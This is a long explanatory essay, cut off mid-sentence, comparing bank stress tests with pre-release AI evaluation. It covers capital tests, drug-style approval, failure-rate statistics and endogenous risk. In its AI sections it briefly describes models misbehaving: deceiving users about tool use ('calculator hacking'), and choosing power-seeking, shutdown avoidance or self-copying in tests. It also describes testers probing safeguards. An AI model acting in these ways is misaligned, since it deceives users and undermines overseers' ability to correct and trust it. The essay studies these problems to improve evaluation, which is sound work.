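# The limits of testing in advance when risk comes from interaction: bank stress tests and AI evaluation

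## What bank stress tests and AI evaluations try to find out

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a specified bad scenario, such as a deep recession, and whether it would have enough capital left. In an AI evaluation before release, a developer or an outside tester runs trials to learn what a system can do, what it tends to do and whether its protections hold. Both are ex ante evaluations, meaning that people rely on an assessment made before the event or the release. Supervisors in the United States have run stress tests on the largest banks since 2009. AI testing is newer and has far fewer settled rules.

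Much of the harm in a banking crisis comes from how banks, depositors and investors react to one another once trouble has started. The same may be true of AI systems that serve millions of users and operate alongside other AI systems. A stress test of one bank or an evaluation of one AI system leaves out these interactions if it holds the surroundings fixed. People disagree about how much such a test can still establish.

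### A bank's capital and how supervisors test it

A bank might have assets of 100, mostly loans plus some bonds and cash, and fund 95 of that with debt, chiefly its customers' deposits. The remaining 5 belongs to its owners and is called capital. Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not cash it has set aside. If borrowers fail to repay loans worth 2, assets fall to 98, the debt is still 95, and capital falls to 3. The owners bear that whole loss, so depositors lose nothing. If loans worth 6 go bad instead, the bank has assets of 94 against debt of 95 and cannot repay everyone. Depositors have reason to withdraw their money well before that point, so supervisors want capital to stay some distance above zero.

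A stress test applies the same arithmetic to an event that has not happened. Supervisors choose a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment climbs and house prices fall, and project what it would do to the bank's loans, securities and income. They then compare the capital that would be left with a pass mark. Suppose the bank starts with capital of 5 and the pass mark is 3. A net loss of 1 would leave it with 4, so it would pass with 1 to spare, while a net loss of 2.5 would leave it 0.5 short. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study written for Microsoft, the law professor Kathryn Judge explains that the regulator usually supplies the scenario and the model, and the bank supplies the data. She adds that a bank that falls short usually has to build up capital by forgoing dividends or share repurchases.

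Real tests express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, requires every large bank to hold at least 4.5 percent, plus a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5 percent. The banks that matter most to the global system must also hold a surcharge of at least 1 percent. Michael Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, explains that since 2020 the buffer has equalled the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. A bank whose ratio would drop by 3 points, and which plans dividends worth half a point, therefore needs 8 percent before any surcharge. This is meant to leave the bank with 4.5 percent after it has gone through the whole scenario and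 paid a year of dividends.

In its June 2026 round, the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a scenario of severe global recession, in which commercial property lost 39 percent of its value and house prices fell by 30 percent. It projected that the banks would have combined losses of nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent. All 32 banks would stay above their minimum capital ratio.

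### The 2009 test and the public money behind it

*Handbook of Financial Stress Testing* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues) notes that stress testing was "hardly new" in 2009. The 2009 test differed in who ran it and what depended on the results. Greg Feldberg (2024), who was a Federal Reserve analyst in 2009, told Congress that supervisors had previously analyzed banks' balance sheets and risk management at a single point in time, and that the 2009 exercise added a forward-looking view.

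Barr recalls from his time at the Treasury that, by the autumn of 2008, investors were asking large banks how much they stood to lose on mortgages, and many banks could not give a credible answer. Investors lost confidence, assumed the worst and sold bank shares. Lower share prices made it harder for banks to raise capital, which made the worst more likely. Supervisors ran the first stress test to try to break this feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause, by giving investors information about the banks.

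The 2009 stress test of American banks was officially called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, described it in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) as an "unprecedented, simultaneous" review of the 19 largest bank holding companies. It used two scenarios, one that followed the consensus forecast and one "more adverse", in which unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. The Federal Reserve's report of the results, also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), explains how losses were estimated from the scenarios. Supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each kind of loan. For the two years of the adverse scenario, the range was 3 to 4 percent for prime mortgages and 21 to 28 percent for subprime ones. Each bank estimated its own losses and could depart from the range if it had evidence.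 Supervisors then checked the estimates against their own benchmarks.

Projected losses totaled about $600 billion. The projected loss rate on loans, 9.1 percent over two years, was higher than in the worst years of the 1930s. To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with a Tier 1 capital ratio above 6 percent and a common equity ratio above 4 percent. Tier 1 is a broad measure of capital, and common equity is the part that takes losses first. Together, the 19 firms started with a common equity ratio of about 5.3 percent. Ten of them fell short by a combined $185 billion, almost all of it in common equity. Asset sales, changes to existing capital and better earnings than the scenario assumed had cut the shortfall to $75 billion by the time the results came out. Nine of the ten raised private money by the six-month deadline, according to Barr, and bank shares recovered.

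Judge argues that investors believed the result because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money itself. Without such a fund, a supervisor who finds a capital shortfall and publishes it may set off the panic the test was meant to calm. That gives the supervisor a strong reason to pick a mild scenario, and because investors know this, they learn little from a clean result. With the fund in place, supervisors could report bad news. In an earlier essay, *Stress Testing During Times of War*, Judge (2020) argues more generally that testing during a crisis is viable only if regulators have the tools to deal with what they find. She also notes that the 2009 supervisors could build their scenario from hardships the economy was already going through. They therefore had less to imagine than supervisors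 do in calm years.

The recovery of 2009 is weak evidence that the loss estimates were right. During the same months, the government was also guaranteeing bank funding and the Federal Reserve was providing large-scale support. Barr credits the government backstop with "a big role" in the success. Because investors received the information and a promise of rescue together, it is impossible to tell from one episode how much each contributed.

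The 2009 test was also mostly a component test, meaning that it tested each bank with its surroundings held fixed. Supervisors examined 19 banks at once under one scenario, so they could see the effects of a shock that hit all of them. But they acknowledged that besides the scenario there were "other factors that had to be assumed constant". A system-wide test would include how other participants react and how those reactions affect each other. Daniel Tarullo (2024), who oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve for years after the crisis, writes that annual stress tests had the potential to improve assessment of the banking system as a whole and to bring more system-wide factors into capital rules. Specialists still treat component and system-wide tests as different. The *Handbook of Financial Stress Testing* has separate parts for "microprudential" tests, which concern the single firm,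 and "macroprudential" tests, which concern the system.

### What developers test before an AI system's release

Evaluators of AI systems test three things: capability, behaviour and safeguards. Capability is what the system can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Testers set it tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software or answering questions a weapons maker would need answered, and count the successes. Behaviour is what the system does when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its permissions. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account controls that a developer uses to stop people from misusing a capability, and testers try to get past them. Because a developer may release a system with a dangerous capability if the safeguards hold, a finding on one point is hard to interpret without the others.

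In AI evaluations, as in bank stress tests, testers choose situations, observe the results and compare them with a threshold. They may test the model alone, meaning the trained network, or the whole system that people will use, including its tools, instructions and filters. A good score for one does not mean the other would also score well.

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, give a formal account of what a regulator can assess by examining an algorithm after training and before use. They call this stage "ex interim", because they keep "ex ante" for the time before training. In their account, a firm trains an algorithm *f* on some data and later uses it in some state of the world θ. A regulator who waits until then sees outcomes *g*<sub>θ</sub>(*f*), which depend on both the algorithm and the state. For example, the number of borrowers who default depends on the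 lender's algorithm for approving loans, but also on who applies and how the economy goes, so a regulator who punishes bad outcomes may be punishing bad luck. A regulator who examines *f* itself before use can judge the firm's own conduct and act before any harm. A regulator can't examine a loan officer's judgement this way, because nobody can write it out in full beforehand.

This is a real advantage, but it depends on an assumption about θ, the state of the world. The model assumes that θ and the training data come from a joint distribution that does not depend on which algorithm the firm chooses. This rules out cases where applicants learn what the algorithm rewards and rewrite their applications, or where rival lenders adopt the same algorithm and all withdraw from the same district at once. In those cases, θ becomes a function of *f* and of every other firm's *f*. The regulator can then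 inspect one algorithm as closely as she likes and still not know the state in which it will operate.

### Three ways a test can mislead

The bank with capital of 5 passed its test with 4 left. If its capital is only 2.5 a year later, below the pass mark of 3, there are three different explanations.

Supervisors may have chosen the wrong scenario. They correctly calculated how a recession would affect the bank, but interest rates rose sharply instead and cut the value of its bonds. The natural remedy is to test more scenarios, including more unusual ones.

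Alternatively, the recession came as imagined, but the model of losses was wrong. Supervisors expected the bank to lose 1, but it lost 2.5 because its borrowers were weaker than the data suggested. Better data help reduce this kind of error. Some loans also default every year, so supervisors can regularly compare predicted losses with actual ones.

In the remaining case, supervisors got both right. The recession came and cost the bank exactly 1. Other banks lost money too, and some responded by no longer lending to firms that owed money to the bank. Others sold the same kind of bonds that the bank held, in some cases because they had to. Bond prices fell, customers defaulted, and the bank lost another 1.5. Economists call this a second-round loss because it is caused by how participants react to the first loss. They call this kind of risk endogenous because it comes from inside the system.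 The bank's own books would not have revealed the second loss, because its size depended on how many other banks held the same bonds and how close each was to its own limit.

These cases overlap more than the example suggests. A scenario in which commercial property prices fall by 39 percent doesn't specify why they fall, and part of the drop may represent panicked selling. Barr notes that the Federal Reserve builds its scenarios with models fitted to historical data, and past crises included such selling. A component test can therefore include reactions about as large as those in past crises, but it cannot show whether today's banks, with their current holdings, would react more strongly.

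AI evaluations can go wrong in the same three ways. Testers may try one style of attack while real attackers use another. They may misjudge what a score means, since a success rate on test tasks does not measure harm. And they may leave out how others react to the system. A shop might test a pricing agent against its competitors' prices from last year and find that it does well. If the competitors then install agents of their own, each responding to the others, last year's prices are no guide to what happens next. Leaving out such reactions is one of several sources of the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests and how it behaves in use.

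### How eight fields handle the problem

Other industries test products before release, and some of those products interact heavily with their surroundings. In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together outside experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Judge's study of bank stress tests was one result. Microsoft Research's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) compares testing in these fields with AI evaluation.

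Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have strict testing before deployment. These regimes often grew out of well-documented failures and rest on decades of detailed technical standards. They give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. Regulators rely on more adaptive arrangements in cybersecurity and bank stress testing, fields with "dynamic and complex interdependencies between the tested system and its external environment". A test in these fields may serve more to produce useful knowledge about risk than to trigger enforcement. In genome editing and nanoscience, experts found it hard to set risk thresholds before anyone knew what a technique would be used for.

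The division is useful but rough. Pharmaceuticals have both strict approval and strong interdependence, and the experts saw a possible trade-off there between testing before release and monitoring afterwards. American bank tests fit their side poorly, since for most of the period since 2020 a bank's result has directly affected how much capital it must hold. The 2026 results are an exception because the Federal Reserve has left requirements unchanged until 2027. Microsoft did not measure which arrangement prevents more harm per dollar or per year of delay, so the comparison shows that regulators in interdependent fields often use tests differently, but not that they are right to. Microsoft also sells AI systems and has a stake in how strictly governments approve them, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

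### Four views of what to do

People who accept that tests leave out reactions disagree about what follows. Some would still base decisions on advance tests, because even an incomplete test with a clear pass mark can prevent irreversible harm. Others argue that the danger comes from interactions between institutions, so banks or AI systems that each pass can still fail together. A third group wants testers to include the missing reactions and examine the whole system at once. A fourth believes the next crisis will escape any test, and would put the effort into buffers, staged release and the means to respond quickly.

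## The case for deciding on tests made in advance

Supporters of deciding on advance tests can argue that a test is useful even if it can't foresee a crisis. An engineer may park forty loaded trucks on a new bridge to learn whether it can hold them, even if she never expects forty trucks to arrive together. Similarly, a supervisor can learn whether a bank would keep enough capital after a 30 percent fall in house prices, even if prices never fall.

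A test also forces disclosure, as it did in 2009, when supervisors made American banks estimate how much they could lose. Testing in advance also lets people make decisions while they are easier to act on. A bank can build up capital far more easily in a calm year than in a panic, and an AI developer can withhold a model before release but can't retrieve it once thousands of people have copied the file.

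Supporters of this view can accept that a test of one bank leaves out other banks' reactions, because capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. The bank that lost 1 to a recession and another 1.5 to other banks' reactions could still repay everyone because it had started with capital of 5, but it would have failed had it started with 2. A capital requirement that supervisors set with one scenario in mind therefore also gives some protection against shocks they didn't think of. AI safeguards are less versatile. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does nothing to restrain an AI agent that sets prices, so AI testers depend more on having picked the right danger.

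### Approval before release

Drug regulation applies this view most fully. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has modelled it since the early 2000s and has also considered whether it would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. To get a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company first tests the new molecule on animals, then checks for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and then for safety and benefit in patients. It submits the results in a large dossier, and the FDA can refuse to let it sell the drug.

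Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A regulator who must approve or reject a product needs sound results to decide, so she can insist on how firms test. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, since her standard is probably higher than their own. A drug company makes more profit from its newest products than from its old ones, so it expects to submit more applications and has good reason to maintain good relations with the regulator. By contrast, an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and President Trump later revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make any release depend on them.

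A regulator has less leverage over a company after approving its product. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a draft marked as preliminary, cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. Of the commitments attached to drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten were late by the end of 2020. Carpenter presents this as a warning that mandated experiments are hard to enforce. It also supports requiring tests before approval, because a company that can't sell until it finishes a study has a strong reason to finish it.

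Approval depends on conditions that drugs largely meet. The regulator must be able to define the product, identify the firms that make it, observe their development and testing, and measure the likely harms with tests. A drug's molecule doesn't change after approval. Pharmacologists know to check the liver and can estimate the probability of what they may find. Insurers generally won't pay for a drug that isn't on an approved list, which makes an illegal market hard to run.

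AI fits approval regulation less well. A customer can retrain a model on new examples or connect it to new tools, and either may change its risks. The firm that deploys a model often didn't build it and may know little about its training. There is no agreed list of possible harms, let alone their probabilities. Regulators also see far less of AI developers than of banks, for which American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. But training a leading model takes so much computing power that outsiders might detect it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell say the obstacles don't prove approval impossible for AI, since policy or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions.

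Two of the mismatches affect when tests should happen and what harm they can detect. A failed drug sits on a shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased AI model and use it. For this reason, *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that tests before release are necessary but come too late, and that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build at all. The other mismatch is that AI harms may spread from one user or system to others. A drug's effect on one patient doesn't usually depend on how many other people are taking it, so a trial on a few thousand patients can reveal most of the harm that matters. A trial of that size can't do the same for an AI system if the damage it does depends on how many people are using it.

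Bank stress tests do not settle how an approval requirement for AI would work, so anyone who proposes stress tests for AI still has to say what should happen to a model that fails. Carpenter writes in his draft that he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a financial product is released. A bank that falls short in a stress test usually keeps operating while it rebuilds its capital.

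### What links a test to later performance

Even a regulator with a veto needs test results that also hold in actual use. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that this requires a causal theory, an account of what produces the outcome, from which she can work out what a test implies for untested cases. Their main example is the crash test, which American regulators run mostly at 56 km/h and the European safety programme at 50. By Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, the force on a car equals its mass times its deceleration. A slower car decelerates less when it hits a wall, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. This inference applies only to lower speeds, so a pass at 50 does not show whether the car would protect them at 80.

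Drug trials rest on theory too. Researchers expect a patient's weight to affect how strongly a drug acts, so they set the dose by weight and recruit patients across the range of weights. The theory helps the regulator choose which cases to sample. It need not be complete to do this, and approved drugs still have side effects that nobody can explain.

Stanovsky and colleagues claim that deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, lacks any such theory. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts its training data well, and any correlation that helps may end up in the weights. The researchers imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. The word "help" happens to appear in every dangerous request on her list and in none of the safe ones. A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would get a perfect score,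 then answer a child who typed "provide instructions for building a bomb". Real models have made similar mistakes, including some that answered questions about pictures and tended to say yes whenever a question contained the phrase "Do you see a".

They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future, and that a human should therefore oversee every high-risk use. They do not oppose acting in advance, and they fear that governments without workable advance tests will resort to punishing harm afterwards. They cite thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants before regulators tightened the rules on trials.

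The best reply is that testers can estimate how often a model fails without knowing why it fails, if they draw inputs at random from real use. A polling firm can't explain how each voter decides, yet a random sample of a thousand voters usually gets within a few points of what the whole electorate thinks. The toy's regulator went wrong by writing her own list. A large enough random sample of what children really ask would have included dangerous requests without the word "help".

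Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this, objecting that developers who keep adjusting their models until they pass a benchmark will end up fitting its quirks, even if it represents real users. This is a good objection to a fixed benchmark, but drawing a new sample for each test avoids the problem. So "however large" is an overstatement. Their argument still holds wherever people use a model in ways that testers had no chance to sample, because a random sample can't support conclusions about those uses, though a causal theory might.

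### Ruling harm out and limiting its rate

Evaluators can argue that a model is safe enough to release because it is unable to do the harm in question. Suppose an attack on a company's network requires finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving through the network unseen. If experts with good tools can't get the model to find the flaw, it can't carry out the whole attack by itself. This argument has some of the logic of a crash test, since failure at one necessary step implies failure of the whole attack. It also holds however many people use the model, because more users can't draw out an ability the model lacks. Such findings can go into a safety case, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

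The argument fails if the testers didn't try hard enough, or if someone adds the missing ability later. CFG cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that the tools and structures around a model can give it dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber skills. The argument also stops applying as soon as a new model can do the task. The developer then has to show that the model will do it only at a low rate.

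Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and see no failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 percent, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, after *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

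*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the number of uses to get the number of failures. At a million uses a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows 1,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 runs can't show that. Testers would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the limit to one failure a day. How low the limit needs to be depends on the harm, since a thousand rude replies a day may be tolerable but a single working recipe for a pathogen is not.

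The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers ran only 30 prompts, 100 times each, they learned much more about those prompts than about any others. If each prompt nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, they have in effect 30 observations, and the limit rises to about 1 in 10.

The other assumption is that people will use the model in much the same way as it was tested. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail and share what they find, so their prompts don't resemble a random sample of last month's traffic. Where AI systems respond to one another, one failure may set off the next, and the average failure rate then gives little idea of how bad the worst day could be.

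Trying each prompt only once can also miss harmful replies, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6 percent of its replies were harmful. When the researchers let it choose words partly at random and collected 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

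Sampling ten thousand replies per request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in 10. About 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version will be harmful. If each is a thousand times less likely from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or 1 in 10,000. This method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate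 for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

### Forecasting wide use from small tests

Two models can have the same clean test record even if one came much closer to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used that difference to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test. For each prompt, they measured an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a *p* of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly not produce the behaviour in a single try. But the highest values of *p* in a small test help predict how high *p* will go among many more prompts.

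The method converts *p*, the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behavior, into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, gives reason to expect that log *S*(*ψ*) roughly follows a straight line, *aψ* + *b*, among the highest scores. The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in *n* should then score above −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Because *a* is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the top score. A test of 1,000 prompts shows how much the score rises between the riskiest 1 in 100 and the riskiest 1 in 1,000, and the line extends that growth to the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

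To check the method, the researchers had a language model write prompts asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts that stood in for deployment. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

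The forecast for the riskiest prompt came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk at 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts missed very badly. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02.

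The forecasts were more accurate on a second task, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice, across varied instructions about the model's job and personality, was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful.

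These are good results for such a small test, but Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts from the same source. They explicitly assumed that real use resembles the test, and their largest simulated deployment was only about a thousand times the size of the test. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic messages from real people, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

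Schwarzer and Niekum trace forecasting errors partly to scores that climb faster than a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of input that are missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million breaks a model, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. When scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common prompts can do well. Stanovsky and colleagues argue something similar, though Schwarzer and Niekum reach it through statistics. They propose retraining the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60, and on the toxic prompts the typical improvement was about threefold.

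The forecasters discussed so far had checked their work only against more prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked theirs against actual releases at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they applied the same grader to real traffic. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model came out.

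When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts were correct about the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, they were correct 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that tests of deep learning models can't indicate future behaviour, and the forecasts didn't require a theory of why the models misbehave.

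For GPT-5.4, the simulation did only about as well overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It was closer in just 11 of the 20 categories, although it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers can reduce.

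The researchers all work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the study on the company's private logs. When the researchers used WildChat conversations instead, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with that much error would still give an outside tester a rough idea.

The simulations replay a single reply to a conversation that someone had with an older model, so they don't capture how users change their behaviour once the new model arrives. The researchers also warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and they recommend separate tests for such failures.

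## The case that the danger arises between institutions

Parking forty trucks on a bridge is a good test of its strength, but trucks, unlike pedestrians, don't react when the bridge moves. London's Millennium Bridge, a 325-metre footbridge, opened on 10 June 2000 and was designed to bear the weight of the crowd easily. Within moments it began to sway from side to side, so much that some people clung to the rails and others felt sick. It had to close for more than 18 months.

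In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the bridge to explain financial crises. They argue that risk arising within financial markets does more damage than shocks from outside, which are like a storm hitting the bridge.

People push slightly sideways as they walk, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. In a crowd these pushes normally cancel out. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they will all fall into step is practically zero, and Danielsson and Shin presume this is why the engineers ignored the possibility. But people on a moving bridge don't walk independently. When a gust of wind shifted the bridge, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. That pushed the bridge further, so they had to adjust again, more strongly. Since the wind will blow sooner or later, Danielsson and Shin conclude that people are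 close to certain to fall into step if enough of them are on the bridge.

The engineers later found that up to 156 people, each extra walker increased the bridge's movement only slightly, but ten more made it grow much faster. Shin (2005), who puts the threshold at 160, points out that there were no outward signs of trouble below it. Someone who had tested the bridge with 20, 50 and then 150 people, and extended the trend to a crowd of thousands, would have declared it safe.

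Endogenous risk requires that people react to their surroundings and that their reactions change those surroundings. Financial markets meet both conditions, and AI agents that set prices against one another might too. Danielsson and Shin compare endogenous risk to poker, and risk from outside the system to roulette. A roulette player can learn the odds from past spins, since nobody's bet affects the ball, but a poker player's chances depend on what the others at the table do. Danielsson and Shin say that risk managers treat markets as roulette. This does little harm while traders hold varied views and positions, but it fails in the crises that risk management is meant for.

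The clearest example for this view is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds had adopted "portfolio insurance", a trading formula meant to keep a fund's value from falling below a set level. As share prices fell, the formula required the fund to sell more shares. This works for one small fund, because other investors will buy. By 1987, funds with about $100 billion were following such formulas, roughly 3 percent of the value of the market. In the three trading days before the crash, prices fell by around 10 percent. The formulas required sales of about $12 billion, but the funds had managed to sell only $4 billion, so a large backlog remained when trading opened on Monday 19 October. A fund could have tested its formula against earlier prices and found that it worked well, because those prices didn't include the effect of so many other funds selling by the same formula.

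Danielsson and Shin therefore warn banks against stress tests that hold the rest of the market fixed. British regulators had already met this problem with their "resilience test", which required life insurers to show that they would stay solvent if the market fell by another 25 percent. In a falling market, an insurer could be tempted to sell shares to pass the test, which would push prices down further. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended the test for several weeks.

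### Ten banks that sell together

The example bank had assets of 100 and capital of 5, and it needed capital of 3 to pass its test. Suppose ten such banks all hold the same kind of asset, and each keeps its assets at 20 times its capital, perhaps because its lenders insist on it.

A shock costs each bank 1, which leaves it with capital of 4 and assets of 99. Twenty times its capital is now 80, so the bank sells assets worth 19 and repays debt with the money. Every 100 of assets the banks sell in total lowers the price by 0.5 percent. For simplicity, each bank completes its sale before the price falls.

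If only one bank has to sell, the price falls by less than 0.1 percent, and the bank loses another 0.08 on its remaining assets of 80. After a few more tiny sales, its capital is about 3.9, well above the pass mark.

If all ten banks sell, their sales total 190 and the price falls by 0.95 percent. Each bank loses 0.76 on what it still holds. Its capital is now 3.24, too little for its remaining assets, so it sells again.

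| Round | Each bank sells | Price falls by | Each bank loses | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shock | 0 | – | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 0.95% | 0.76 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 0.72% | 0.47 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 0.44% | 0.25 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0.23% | 0.12 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.11% | 0.05 | 2.35 |
| All later rounds | 1.8 | 0.09% | 0.04 | 2.31 |

All ten banks drop below 3 in the second round. A component test would have passed them all, because it would have put each bank's capital at 4, or at 3.9 if the tester had allowed for the effect of the bank's own sales.

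The result depends heavily on the price effect, which is made up. If every 100 sold lowered the price by 0.25 percent instead of 0.5, each bank would end with about 3.4 and all ten would pass. The result also depends on how many banks sell. With seven, each would end just above 3, and with eight, at about 2.8. The losses grow fairly smoothly as more banks sell, so the example has no sudden threshold like the bridge's, and the banks go from pass to fail because the supervisor has drawn a line at 3.

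The fixed multiple of 20 matters even more. A bank that let its assets rise to 25 times its capital wouldn't need to sell anything, and if all ten banks did so, each would keep its capital of 4. If each sale lowers the price permanently, selling slowly would help only if new buyers or new capital arrived in the meantime.

Another problem is that real tests set the pass mark as a ratio, not a fixed amount. Each of the ten banks ends with capital of 2.31 and assets of about 46, a ratio of 5 percent, the same as at the start. A supervisor who looked only at that ratio would judge all ten banks healthy, although they had shed more than half their assets and their owners had lost more than half their capital. If those assets were loans to businesses, many borrowers would have to find another lender.

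### Estimates for real banks

*Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2011) extends this reasoning to any number of banks and kinds of asset. Suppose bank *n* has assets *a*<sub>*n*</sub> and debt of *b*<sub>*n*</sub> times its capital, and a shock destroys a share *r*<sub>*n*</sub> of its assets. To restore its ratio of debt to capital, it must sell assets worth *a*<sub>*n*</sub> × *b*<sub>*n*</sub> × *r*<sub>*n*</sub>. For the example bank, this is 100 × 19 × 0.01, or 19.

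The other ingredient is *γ*<sub>*n*</sub>, the loss that all the banks together suffer for each unit that bank *n* sells. To find it, one takes each kind of asset in turn and multiplies its share of bank *n*'s portfolio by the price fall per unit sold and by the total amount that all banks hold. The results are then added up. *γ*<sub>*n*</sub> is therefore large when a bank owns things that are hard to sell and that many other banks also own. Greenwood and colleagues define the "aggregate vulnerability" of the system as the total loss from forced sales divided by *E*, the banks' combined capital:

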